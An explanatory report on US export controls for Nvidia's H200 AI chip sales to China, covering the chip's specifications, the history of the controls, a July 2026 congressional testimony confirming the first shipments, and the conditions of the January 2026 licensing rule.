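# Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China and the July 2026 testimony that confirmed them

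## The H200 and US chip controls before the sales were allowed

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that shipments of Nvidia's H200 artificial-intelligence chip to China had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and had since stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

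The H200 is a processor for training and running AI models, designed by the American company Nvidia. Since 2022, US rules have limited which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy. Those rules kept the H200 out of China from its launch until December 2025, when President Donald Trump said he would allow its sale there. A sale now requires a US licence, a payment of 25 percent to the US government and China's consent to the import.

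### What an AI chip does

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers set through training. During training, the model makes predictions about large amounts of text or other data, software measures how wrong they are, and the chips calculate how to adjust each weight to make the next predictions slightly better. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times, usually on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. The chips use them to process a user's question and produce the answer one fragment of text, or token, at a time. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) because they do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* lists both among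 the uses of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, matters a great deal for inference. A model's weights sit in memory beside the processor, and the chip has to read through them to produce each token. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 fills 70 gigabytes when stored at one byte per weight. The H200 can move 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so one pass through the model takes about 15 milliseconds. A single conversation therefore can't run faster than about 70 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

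Memory also limits how many users a chip can serve at once. Operators process many users' requests together so that each pass through the weights serves all of them, but every open conversation takes up its own memory. In a comparison on Nvidia's product page, one H200 running Llama 2 handled 32 requests at a time and produced 1.9 times as much output as one H100, its predecessor, which handled eight. With GPT-3, an older OpenAI model whose 175 billion weights Nvidia spread over eight chips, the H200 produced 1.6 times as much. These are Nvidia's own preliminary figures from tests it chose, though the H200's larger memory would be expected to give it an advantage. Training needs memory too, since the chips must hold the corrections to the weights and many intermediate results as well as the weights themselves.

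Nvidia gives these specifications for the SXM version of the H200, the one that goes into large AI servers:

| Specification | H200 | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 141 gigabytes | How large a model, and how many conversations, one chip can hold |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 terabytes a second | How fast the chip can read the weights |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 1,979 trillion operations a second | Training, and inference at higher precision |
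| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 3,958 trillion operations a second | Inference and training at lower precision |
| Link to neighbouring chips | 900 gigabytes a second | How well several chips work as one |
| Power | Up to 700 watts | Electricity and cooling |

The two speeds are peak figures, and real workloads run slower. Customers seldom use one chip alone. A standard server board carries eight, with 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, according to Nvidia (2023).

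### Between the H20 and Blackwell

Nvidia announced the H200, the most powerful chip of its Hopper generation, in November 2023 and expected the first systems to ship in the second quarter of 2024. It improved on the H100 through its memory, which Nvidia said was nearly twice as large and 1.4 times as fast. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed.

The H20 is also a Hopper chip, but Nvidia designed it primarily for China and deliberately made it weak enough to fit under the US limits of the time. Richard Windsor, founder of the industry blog Radio Free Mobile, estimated its computing throughput at 14 percent of that of Nvidia's high-end Hopper chip, Mobile World Live reported. By that estimate, an H200 does roughly seven times as much arithmetic as an H20. The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller because Nvidia reduced the H20's computing throughput but kept its memory fast. The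 H20 was therefore respectable for running large models, though poor for training them.

SiliconANGLE's *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs* (2025) described the H200 as one generation behind Nvidia's best when Trump allowed it into China. The H200 is a Hopper chip, and American customers were already buying the next generation, Blackwell. Both "one of Nvidia's most powerful chips" and "an older chip" are therefore fair descriptions, and people arguing for or against the sales tend to choose the one that suits them.

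### Licences and lists

About 95 percent of items exported from the United States need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The exceptions include many "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that Kessler heads, controls exports of these products. Whether a product needs a licence depends on its technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and what for.

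An export licence permits a particular transaction, specifying the product, the buyer and the maximum quantity. BIS officials review applications under a policy set by the rules. Under a presumption of denial, they normally refuse, so exporters have little reason to apply. Under case-by-case review, they decide whether the sale meets stated conditions. In January 2026 the H200 moved from the first policy to the second. Every sale still needed a licence, but exporters had a much better chance of getting one.

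Chip controls of this sort apply to a product and its destination, while the Entity List applies to particular customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the list in February 1997 to name foreign organisations that might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds to cover other activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A listed company may need a licence even for goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. Each entry states which goods it covers and how officials will review applications, and the most common policy is a presumption of denial, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides which names to add or remove. The requirements do not automatically extend to a listed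 company's legally separate subsidiaries, though an exporter who knows that goods are going to one should check that they won't end up with the parent.

News reports often also mention a second list, the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the Section 1260H list after the provision that created it. It names companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and that the Pentagon considers either connected to China's armed forces or contributors to its defence industry. The list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing. Since 30 June 2026, the department has not been allowed to buy directly from listed companies. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains that listing does not prohibit exports to a company, although BIS has treated being on an earlier Pentagon list as a warning sign that calls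 for more checks on the buyer.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to its list of companies it says aid China's military, according to a count by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). They included the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu. Only weeks earlier, sources had told Reuters that the Commerce Department had cleared Alibaba and other Chinese companies to buy H200s. No rule required the two departments to agree.

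### From the first controls to the H20

Nvidia says the US government began restricting its chips in August 2022, when it imposed licence requirements that covered the company's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100. General rules followed on 7 October, restricting China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips at home. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said China used such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and decisions, and commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who then held Kessler's post, said he aimed to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. The announcement also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

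A manufacturer can avoid a control based on a technical threshold by building a product that falls just below it. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its two restricted chips with slower links to other chips. In October 2023 the government revised the thresholds, and the new ones covered the A800 and H800, several less powerful products and a gaming card, the RTX 4090. The new rule also applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China wherever they took delivery, which made it harder for a Chinese group to buy through a foreign subsidiary. The H200 came out in November 2023 and was well over the limit.

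Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which sold well for a time. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for links to other chips, or a combination of the two, and that the government had cited the risk that such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. After two and a half years of limiting arithmetic speed, officials were now restricting a chip for the features that made it useful despite its slow arithmetic. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported that the requirement also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

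Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its revenue for that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

The policy changed again within months, when the US government granted licences in August 2025 for some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers. Officials said they expected the Treasury to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring this. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records about $60 million in sales under the licences, little more than 1 percent of what the H20 had earned in the last quarter before the licence requirement. It also reports that the Chinese government had discouraged customers from buying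 Nvidia's data-center products, including those designed to comply with US rules.

In May 2025 the Trump administration also announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule, a much wider plan that the Biden administration had published that January. The rule would have required licences for chips such as the H200 worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

### What China was worth to Nvidia

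Bloomberg has reported that China brought in a quarter of Nvidia's revenue as recently as 2022 and less than 10 percent later on. The company's accounts show a less even decline. Nvidia's *Segment Information* breaks revenue down by where customers have their headquarters:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Total revenue | China, including Hong Kong | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
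| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled in the year after the 2023 tightening and fell only in the year of the H20 restriction. Growth elsewhere explains most of the drop in China's share that year. If Chinese customers had spent as much in fiscal 2026 as the year before, they would still have accounted for less than 12 percent of the total. These figures include gaming and other products as well as AI chips, and they count what Chinese companies bought for delivery outside China. For data-center revenue alone, Lim (2024) reported in Fortune that China supplied only a "mid-single-digit percentage" in February 2024, just after the October 2023 rule took hold. By January 2026, Nvidia said it was effectively shut out of China's market for data-center computing.

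### The December 2025 decision

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, lobbied for months to regain access to the Chinese market. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on Truth Social, his social network, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would take 25 percent of the sales, as Fortune (2025) reported. Trump said he had told the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and that Xi had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

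The deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* reported that officials regarded the H200 as a compromise between letting China have Blackwell, which Trump had declined to do, and sending no American chips at all, which they believed would help Huawei, a Chinese maker of competing AI chips, win customers. Their reasoning depended on Chinese companies being free to buy the H200 once Washington allowed it. *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) pointed out that Beijing had already told companies not to use American technology, and the $60 million of H20 sales also gave little reason for optimism.

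Trump did not specify a number of chips or any conditions beyond a general assurance about national security. His post did not change the regulations, so Nvidia could not ship H200s to China until BIS rewrote its licensing policy in January 2026.

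## What the official told Congress on 14 July 2026

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, disclosed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a few H200s had gone to China. He was answering questions at a hearing on the agency's fiscal year 2027 budget, six months after BIS changed its licensing policy.

### A budget hearing

Kessler, the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, was the only witness, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). The Senate confirmed him in March 2025, according to the legislative news service Legis1 (2026). This was his first appearance before the committee in over a year. In June 2025 he had defended an earlier budget request before its South and Central Asia subcommittee, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Since then BIS had started approving Chinese buyers for the H200. Kessler was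 reviewing every application for an AI chip licence himself, according to reports cited in April by Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026).

In his written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he mainly argued that BIS was punishing more violations of the export rules and needed more people to do it. He did not mention the H200. Monetary penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration wanted to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65.

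Legis1 put the proposed BIS budget at $450 million, an increase of $215 million, which implies a current budget of about $235 million. An increase that large gave Congress reason to look at the request closely. The administration had asked for $303 million a year earlier and seems to have received much less, so Kessler had reason to worry about the new request.

### "Very few shipments"

Kessler described the H200 shipments several times without giving a number. "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," he told the committee, according to AsiaOne. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quoted a fuller version: "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place". Kessler then called the quantity "trivial".

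The fuller version is more useful because it shows what he was counting. An exporter ships "against" a licence when a delivery uses up part of the quantity that the licence allows. Kessler was therefore counting only chips that BIS had permitted Nvidia or another company to send, not smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centers abroad. In *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) took "very few" to mean few relative to the number of licences BIS had granted. That reading would allow for a larger number of chips, but Kessler also spoke of a "very small quantity of chips", which is hard to read as a comparison.

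The word "equivalents" extended the statement beyond Nvidia, presumably to chips of similar performance such as AMD's, which BIS had also begun to license for Chinese customers. If so, deliveries of AMD's chips were very small too. Quaggin reported that the statement covered Hong Kong as well as mainland China. It did not cover chips that a Chinese company might have received at a data center in another country, such as Malaysia.

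In public, Kessler withheld the number of chips and the names of the buyers. He said the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, but he did not elaborate. Some members of Congress could therefore check his description against the department's records, but the public could not. "Very few" could describe a single eight-chip server or several thousand chips. Licence figures that became public in November showed approvals for nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Even 9,000 delivered chips would equal about 1 percent of that total.

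Even so, Kessler confirmed H200 shipments to China after other officials had said there were none. In February one of his colleagues told the same committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said much the same in April. Reuters still found no deliveries in May. If that report was right, the first licensed chips went out in the two months or so before the hearing.

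The testimony newly confirmed that Nvidia had exported H200 chips to China. Nvidia had already recorded about $60 million of licensed sales of the much less powerful H20, so Financial News' *U.S. Commerce Department Says Only Tiny Number of NVIDIA H200 Chips* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, was slightly too broad in calling the testimony the first official confirmation that Nvidia's AI chip exports to China had resumed. Nvidia declined to comment.

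Kessler also defended how BIS chose the buyers. He said officials considered each application separately and had rejected some because the applicants did not meet the national security requirements. Buyers had to accept inspections and audits of how they used the chips. FDD pointed out that he had not said whether any inspections had taken place. Deliveries were so recent that there may have been little to inspect. Inspections would matter much more if Nvidia began shipping in volume, and Kessler did not rule out further sales. BIS would then have to show that it could check on buyers in China with an enforcement staff that Kessler said was already overstretched.

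BIS had already cleared around ten Chinese companies by May, so the small number of shipments was not evidence that it was being strict. Lutnick had blamed the lack of sales on the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to invest in domestic chips. Kessler could reasonably call the shipments up to 14 July trivial, but the total could rise quickly without any new decision in Washington.

### Three more companies

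On the day of the hearing Reuters named three more Chinese companies with permission to buy advanced American chips, citing documents and two sources. The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* carried the report:

| Company | Business | Chips it may buy |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE Kangxun Telecom | Unit of ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment | Nvidia H200 |
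| Maginfra | Server maker | Nvidia H200 |
| Zhuhai Hengqin Yunxiang Zhisheng Network Technology | Subsidiary of Kingsoft, a cloud computing company | AMD chips that compete with the H200 |

Until then, the known buyers had mostly been China's largest internet companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and large electronics distributors. The new names suggested that BIS was approving a wider range of businesses. It is also harder for outsiders to tell who will use Maginfra's chips than Alibaba's, because Maginfra is a server maker, and server makers normally build chips into machines for other companies.

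The Reuters report did not contradict Kessler, because it concerned permission to buy and did not say that any of the three companies had received chips. It did hint that deliveries might increase. The sources said some Chinese cloud companies had recently told partners and clients that they might soon be able to get H200s, which pointed to progress in China's own import reviews. BIS did not immediately reply to Reuters, and the three companies' groups, Nvidia and AMD did not respond.

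### The Entity List

Several members were more concerned that BIS had stopped adding Chinese companies to the Entity List. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, brought up Tencent and Alibaba, both reported H200 buyers, and two makers of memory chips. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had added none since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China" and of weakening existing safeguards, partly by approving licences to export advanced AI chips to China.

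Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding back more than 100 additions to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The companies it had flagged as security risks included DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, and the memory chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies. These decisions affect H200 sales because BIS would normally refuse a licence for a listed company. According to FDD, DeepSeek is one of the companies that Beijing has reportedly allowed to buy H200s. Because the Commerce Department left DeepSeek off the list, it could still be granted a licence.

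Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the restrictions on companies already listed. Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026), a podcast for export control specialists, argues that most coverage of the hearing missed this argument. On its reading, Kessler wanted people to judge BIS by its enforcement rather than by how many rules it wrote or companies it listed.

He offered some support for this in his testimony, citing a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems over chip design software, and a $36 million settlement with Bosch. None of these cases was about AI chips, though he also mentioned an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. Heavy penalties may well make exporters more careful, but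 they do not address Meeks's complaint, because BIS cannot enforce Entity List restrictions against a company it has not listed.

The United States had also suspended a rule extending Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, under a deal with China reached in Busan, South Korea. The one-year suspension was due to last until 9 November 2026. Legis1 expected the pause in new listings to last at least until the autumn too, although the suspension did not in itself prevent BIS from adding names.

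### Blackwell chips abroad

Kessler's hardest exchange was with Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee that oversees BIS and the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports. That same afternoon, Huizenga praised the administration's programme for exporting American AI, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026).

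Huizenga was angry about guidance that BIS had issued on 31 May. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported that the guidance said sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries need a licence. Some of those subsidiaries might already have obtained Blackwell chips. Huizenga asked why the guidance let Chinese companies keep any Blackwells "that they may have gotten through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler answered that companies without a licence for the chips should report the violation themselves. Huizenga wanted BIS to tell the Chinese plainly that they could not keep the chips. He said that he and Kessler had already discussed this several times, and accused Kessler of talking in "a frickin' circle".

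Kessler's answer left a gap because a company that smuggled chips has little reason to report itself, though one that bought them by mistake might do so in the hope of a lighter penalty. Self-reporting also does not settle who keeps the hardware. Kessler's H200 statement was too narrow to show how much American computing power China has. He could be right that licensed deliveries were trivial while Chinese companies held many more powerful chips elsewhere.

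Young Kim, the Republican who chairs the East Asia and Pacific subcommittee, raised a concern that Chinese companies might also obtain American-designed AI chips through overseas foundry subsidiaries, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026). A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Kim also asked about efforts to align Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

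### More rules to come

Four days before the hearing, the administration had decided to loosen controls on exports to the United Arab Emirates, including Nvidia's AI chips, and Kessler defended that decision. He also argued that the AI Diffusion rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan, would have held back the global AI industry. "I don't think the rule is worth replacing," he said.

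He nevertheless promised "future regulatory action in the area of chips and AI", but did not say what it would be or when it would come. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

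## How a US licence for an H200 is granted

Trump's promise to allow H200 sales took legal effect on 15 January 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, officials must consider an application on its merits if the chip falls below two technical ceilings and the exporter certifies a series of points about supply, testing and the buyer. Officials can still refuse an application that meets these conditions.

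The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips that reach China from a third country and for chips that one company in China passes to another, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so an H200 bound for Shanghai has to go to the United States first, where a laboratory tests it and the government can collect its 25 percent. BIS also presumes denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than in Malaysia.

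### The two ceilings

A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP combines the number of calculations a chip can do with the length of the numbers it uses:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP can be calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers. Many chips work twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is the same at both lengths. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

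Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes that many of a model's weights are zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip half of the work. US rules count the speed without this shortcut, about 989.5 trillion, so the H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Using the advertised speed would give 31,664 and wrongly put the chip over the limit.

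The table shows the same calculation for three other chips, using their commonly quoted 16-bit speeds without the shortcut. The B200 is a standard Blackwell chip for data centers.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
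| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than 0.5 percent below the TPP ceiling. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, since BIS named the MI325X and the H200 as its two examples of qualifying chips. The B200 is well over both ceilings.

BIS set no ceiling on the speed of the links between chips, which Nvidia had reduced to make the A800 and H800. An exporter now only has to report that speed, along with the chip's memory capacity and peak power use. The government also used the two ceilings for a tariff it introduced at the same time, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

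### Supply to American customers

The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that sending the chips to China will not delay any new or existing order from a customer in the United States for domestic use. This applies to orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, not just the H200. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

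BIS could check the part about delays against Nvidia's order book and its normal delivery times. If an American cloud company is waiting longer than usual for its Blackwells, BIS has grounds to question a shipment to China.

Foundry capacity is much harder to check because it depends on what a factory would otherwise have made. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, uses closely related processes for Hopper and Blackwell. A sceptic could therefore argue that every newly made H200 takes the place of a Blackwell. Nvidia could reply that something else, such as a shortage of memory, was limiting Blackwell production. BIS would have trouble deciding who was right, since Nvidia and its suppliers hold most of the relevant figures. The question hardly arises for H200s already in stock.

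### The limit tied to American sales

For any one type of chip, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US total covers shipments from the day the chip went on sale to the date of the licence application. BIS stated the limit in numbers of chips in its introduction to the rule, which is equivalent for the H200 because every H200 has the same TPP.

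If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Before any of those chips had shipped to China, Nvidia might apply to sell 75,000 to each of seven Chinese companies. Each application would be well within the limit, but together they would total 525,000. BIS therefore has to keep a running total across licences.

The exporter supplies the evidence, and BIS can compare it with sales records. But Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so it may depend on them to know which chips stayed in the United States. A chip that an American company installs in a data center abroad does not count towards the American total, and an exporter that counted it would raise its allowance for China.

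The limit makes it harder to design a chip just for the Chinese market, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip that no American customer has bought has an allowance of zero. BIS also said in its summary of the rule that the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, though the regulation does not repeat this. A slowed-down Blackwell for China would probably not qualify even with a TPP below 21,000.

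For the same reason, the H20 may gain nothing from being so far below the ceilings. Its licence requirement also came from the separate notice of April 2025, so the new policy may not govern it.

### Testing in the United States

An independent laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the tests there. It can't be controlled by a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo, or have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. Its staff check that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and links to other chips are no better than the exporter stated in its application. They can test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip.

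The laboratory certifies the results, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS before shipping. This is probably the easiest condition to verify, since the chips are in the United States and another laboratory could repeat the measurements. A sample could miss a small number of more powerful chips in a large batch. The exporter also pays for the tests, which gives the laboratory some reason to keep the exporter happy. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

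The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement of the rule that the tests would verify a product's "performance and security", but the regulation lists only performance measurements and does not define a security test. Testing can confirm that a crate contains H200s, but it does not help BIS learn who uses the chips after they arrive.

### Buyers and their customers

Many of the Chinese companies that want H200s run cloud businesses, which rent out computing power over a network. A military laboratory could rent an H200 from a company with a licence instead of buying one. The exporter must therefore give BIS a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, known as "know your customer" procedures. It must also describe the site's physical security and list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

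Cloud companies face further restrictions. The exporter verifies that they will not let barred organisations use an algorithm trained on the chips, and that they will not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models. Taken literally, the second restriction would stop it from doing so for a model trained on licensed H200s, because anyone could download the weights. BIS would struggle to prove a breach, since a model's weights do not normally reveal which chips it was trained on.

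Brian Mast called the customer checks "significant" at a hearing the day after BIS released the rule. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Joe Biden, objected that the rule would rely on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their own customers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

Finer's criticism is strong because BIS learns about customers indirectly. A cloud company asks a customer who it is, then tells Nvidia, which tells BIS. Nvidia signs the application but may have no way of knowing whether a small software company in Shenzhen is renting chips for somebody else. BIS could send inspectors or ask for the cloud company's records, but a customer who lied to the cloud company would look legitimate in those records too.

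Intermediaries between Nvidia and the final user add another difficulty. Senior members of two House committees questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, on 2 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he confirmed Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, to facilitate H200 sales. Maginfra is the server maker that Reuters named in July as a licensed buyer. The committee described both firms as reported fronts, and its members asked Teter about reports that the firms might be involved in smuggling. Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

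Under the January rule, it matters which company ends up with the chips, because BIS assesses a particular buyer, its site and its customers, and that assessment doesn't cover a company that later receives the chips from the buyer. This is presumably why BIS still applies a presumption of denial to transfers inside China. If Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, did not see the point of the restriction, the company may not have put much effort into enforcing it. However, the committee's account is a short summary by its Republican majority, and Teter may have been making a narrower point.

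### Military and weapons uses

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Companies on the Entity List and people or companies under certain US sanctions may not take part in the sale. The exporter must also confirm that neither these parties nor any military user will have remote access to the chips.

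Officials can check the names in an application against the lists and US intelligence about the buyer. They can't learn much from the hardware, because the same H200 can run a shopping assistant or analyse satellite images. An army could also work through an ordinary company that isn't on any list. The condition depends heavily on the Entity List being up to date, and the Commerce Department had stopped adding Chinese companies to it.

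The rule does not mention the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Some buyers that BIS approved are on it, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon's findings are evidence about a buyer, but the rule does not require BIS to explain why it gave them little weight. BIS could defend the approvals by pointing out that the Pentagon's criteria are broader than its own definition of a military user.

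### From filing to decision

An exporter applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, and attaches its certifications and data. An exporter that has not yet completed the certification can promise to submit it before the chips leave the country, so BIS can approve a sale before a laboratory has tested any of the chips. If an application includes neither the certification nor the promise, BIS reverts to a presumption of denial.

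BIS does not decide alone. Under an executive order that President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, the Defense, State and Energy departments may also review applications. The standard procedure works like this:

1. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS refers it to the other departments, decides it or returns it.
2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. BIS treats silence as having no objection.
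3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee. Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints, considers their views and decides.
4. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.

The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting some delays, such as time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant.

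An approval usually comes with conditions that bind the exporter and often the buyer. BIS appears to have set at least one that is not in the January rule, a limit on how many chips each buyer can get from each manufacturer. Seven of the nine approvals that EconoTimes listed by buyer were for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that this is the limit.

BIS returns an application without action if, for example, it is incomplete or the sale does not need a licence. A return is not a refusal, and the exporter can correct the application and apply again, but this may delay the shipment.

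Before refusing a licence, BIS tells the applicant that it intends to do so and why. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Neither Kessler's July testimony nor the licence records the House committee released in November show how many H200 applicants BIS rejected. According to the committee, BIS had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had applied to sell, and the applications for the rest may have been refused, returned or still under review.

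### How the conditions took shape

Some of the companies that wanted the chips helped edit the conditions. Around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter a draft of the national security conditions for H200 sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter passed it to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call between US government departments and explained what the Chinese companies wanted. The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, also describes Nvidia as the intermediary between the Commerce Department and Alibaba and ByteDance.

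The committee's headline was that "Chinese military companies" had helped write US security conditions. That is somewhat unfair to Kessler about Alibaba and Baidu, since the Pentagon did not add them to its list until June. Regulators also have good reasons to consult the companies they regulate. A buyer knows whether it can keep the records an auditor would need, and a condition that no Chinese company would accept amounts to a ban.

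Even so, this went beyond ordinary consultation. The conditions exist because US officials do not fully trust the buyers, yet the buyers commented on the draft, and an American supplier with billions of dollars at stake spoke for them. How much their involvement mattered depends on the edits they requested. A request for a longer deadline would be harmless, unlike a request to limit inspections. The committee's summary does not list the edits or say whether officials accepted them.

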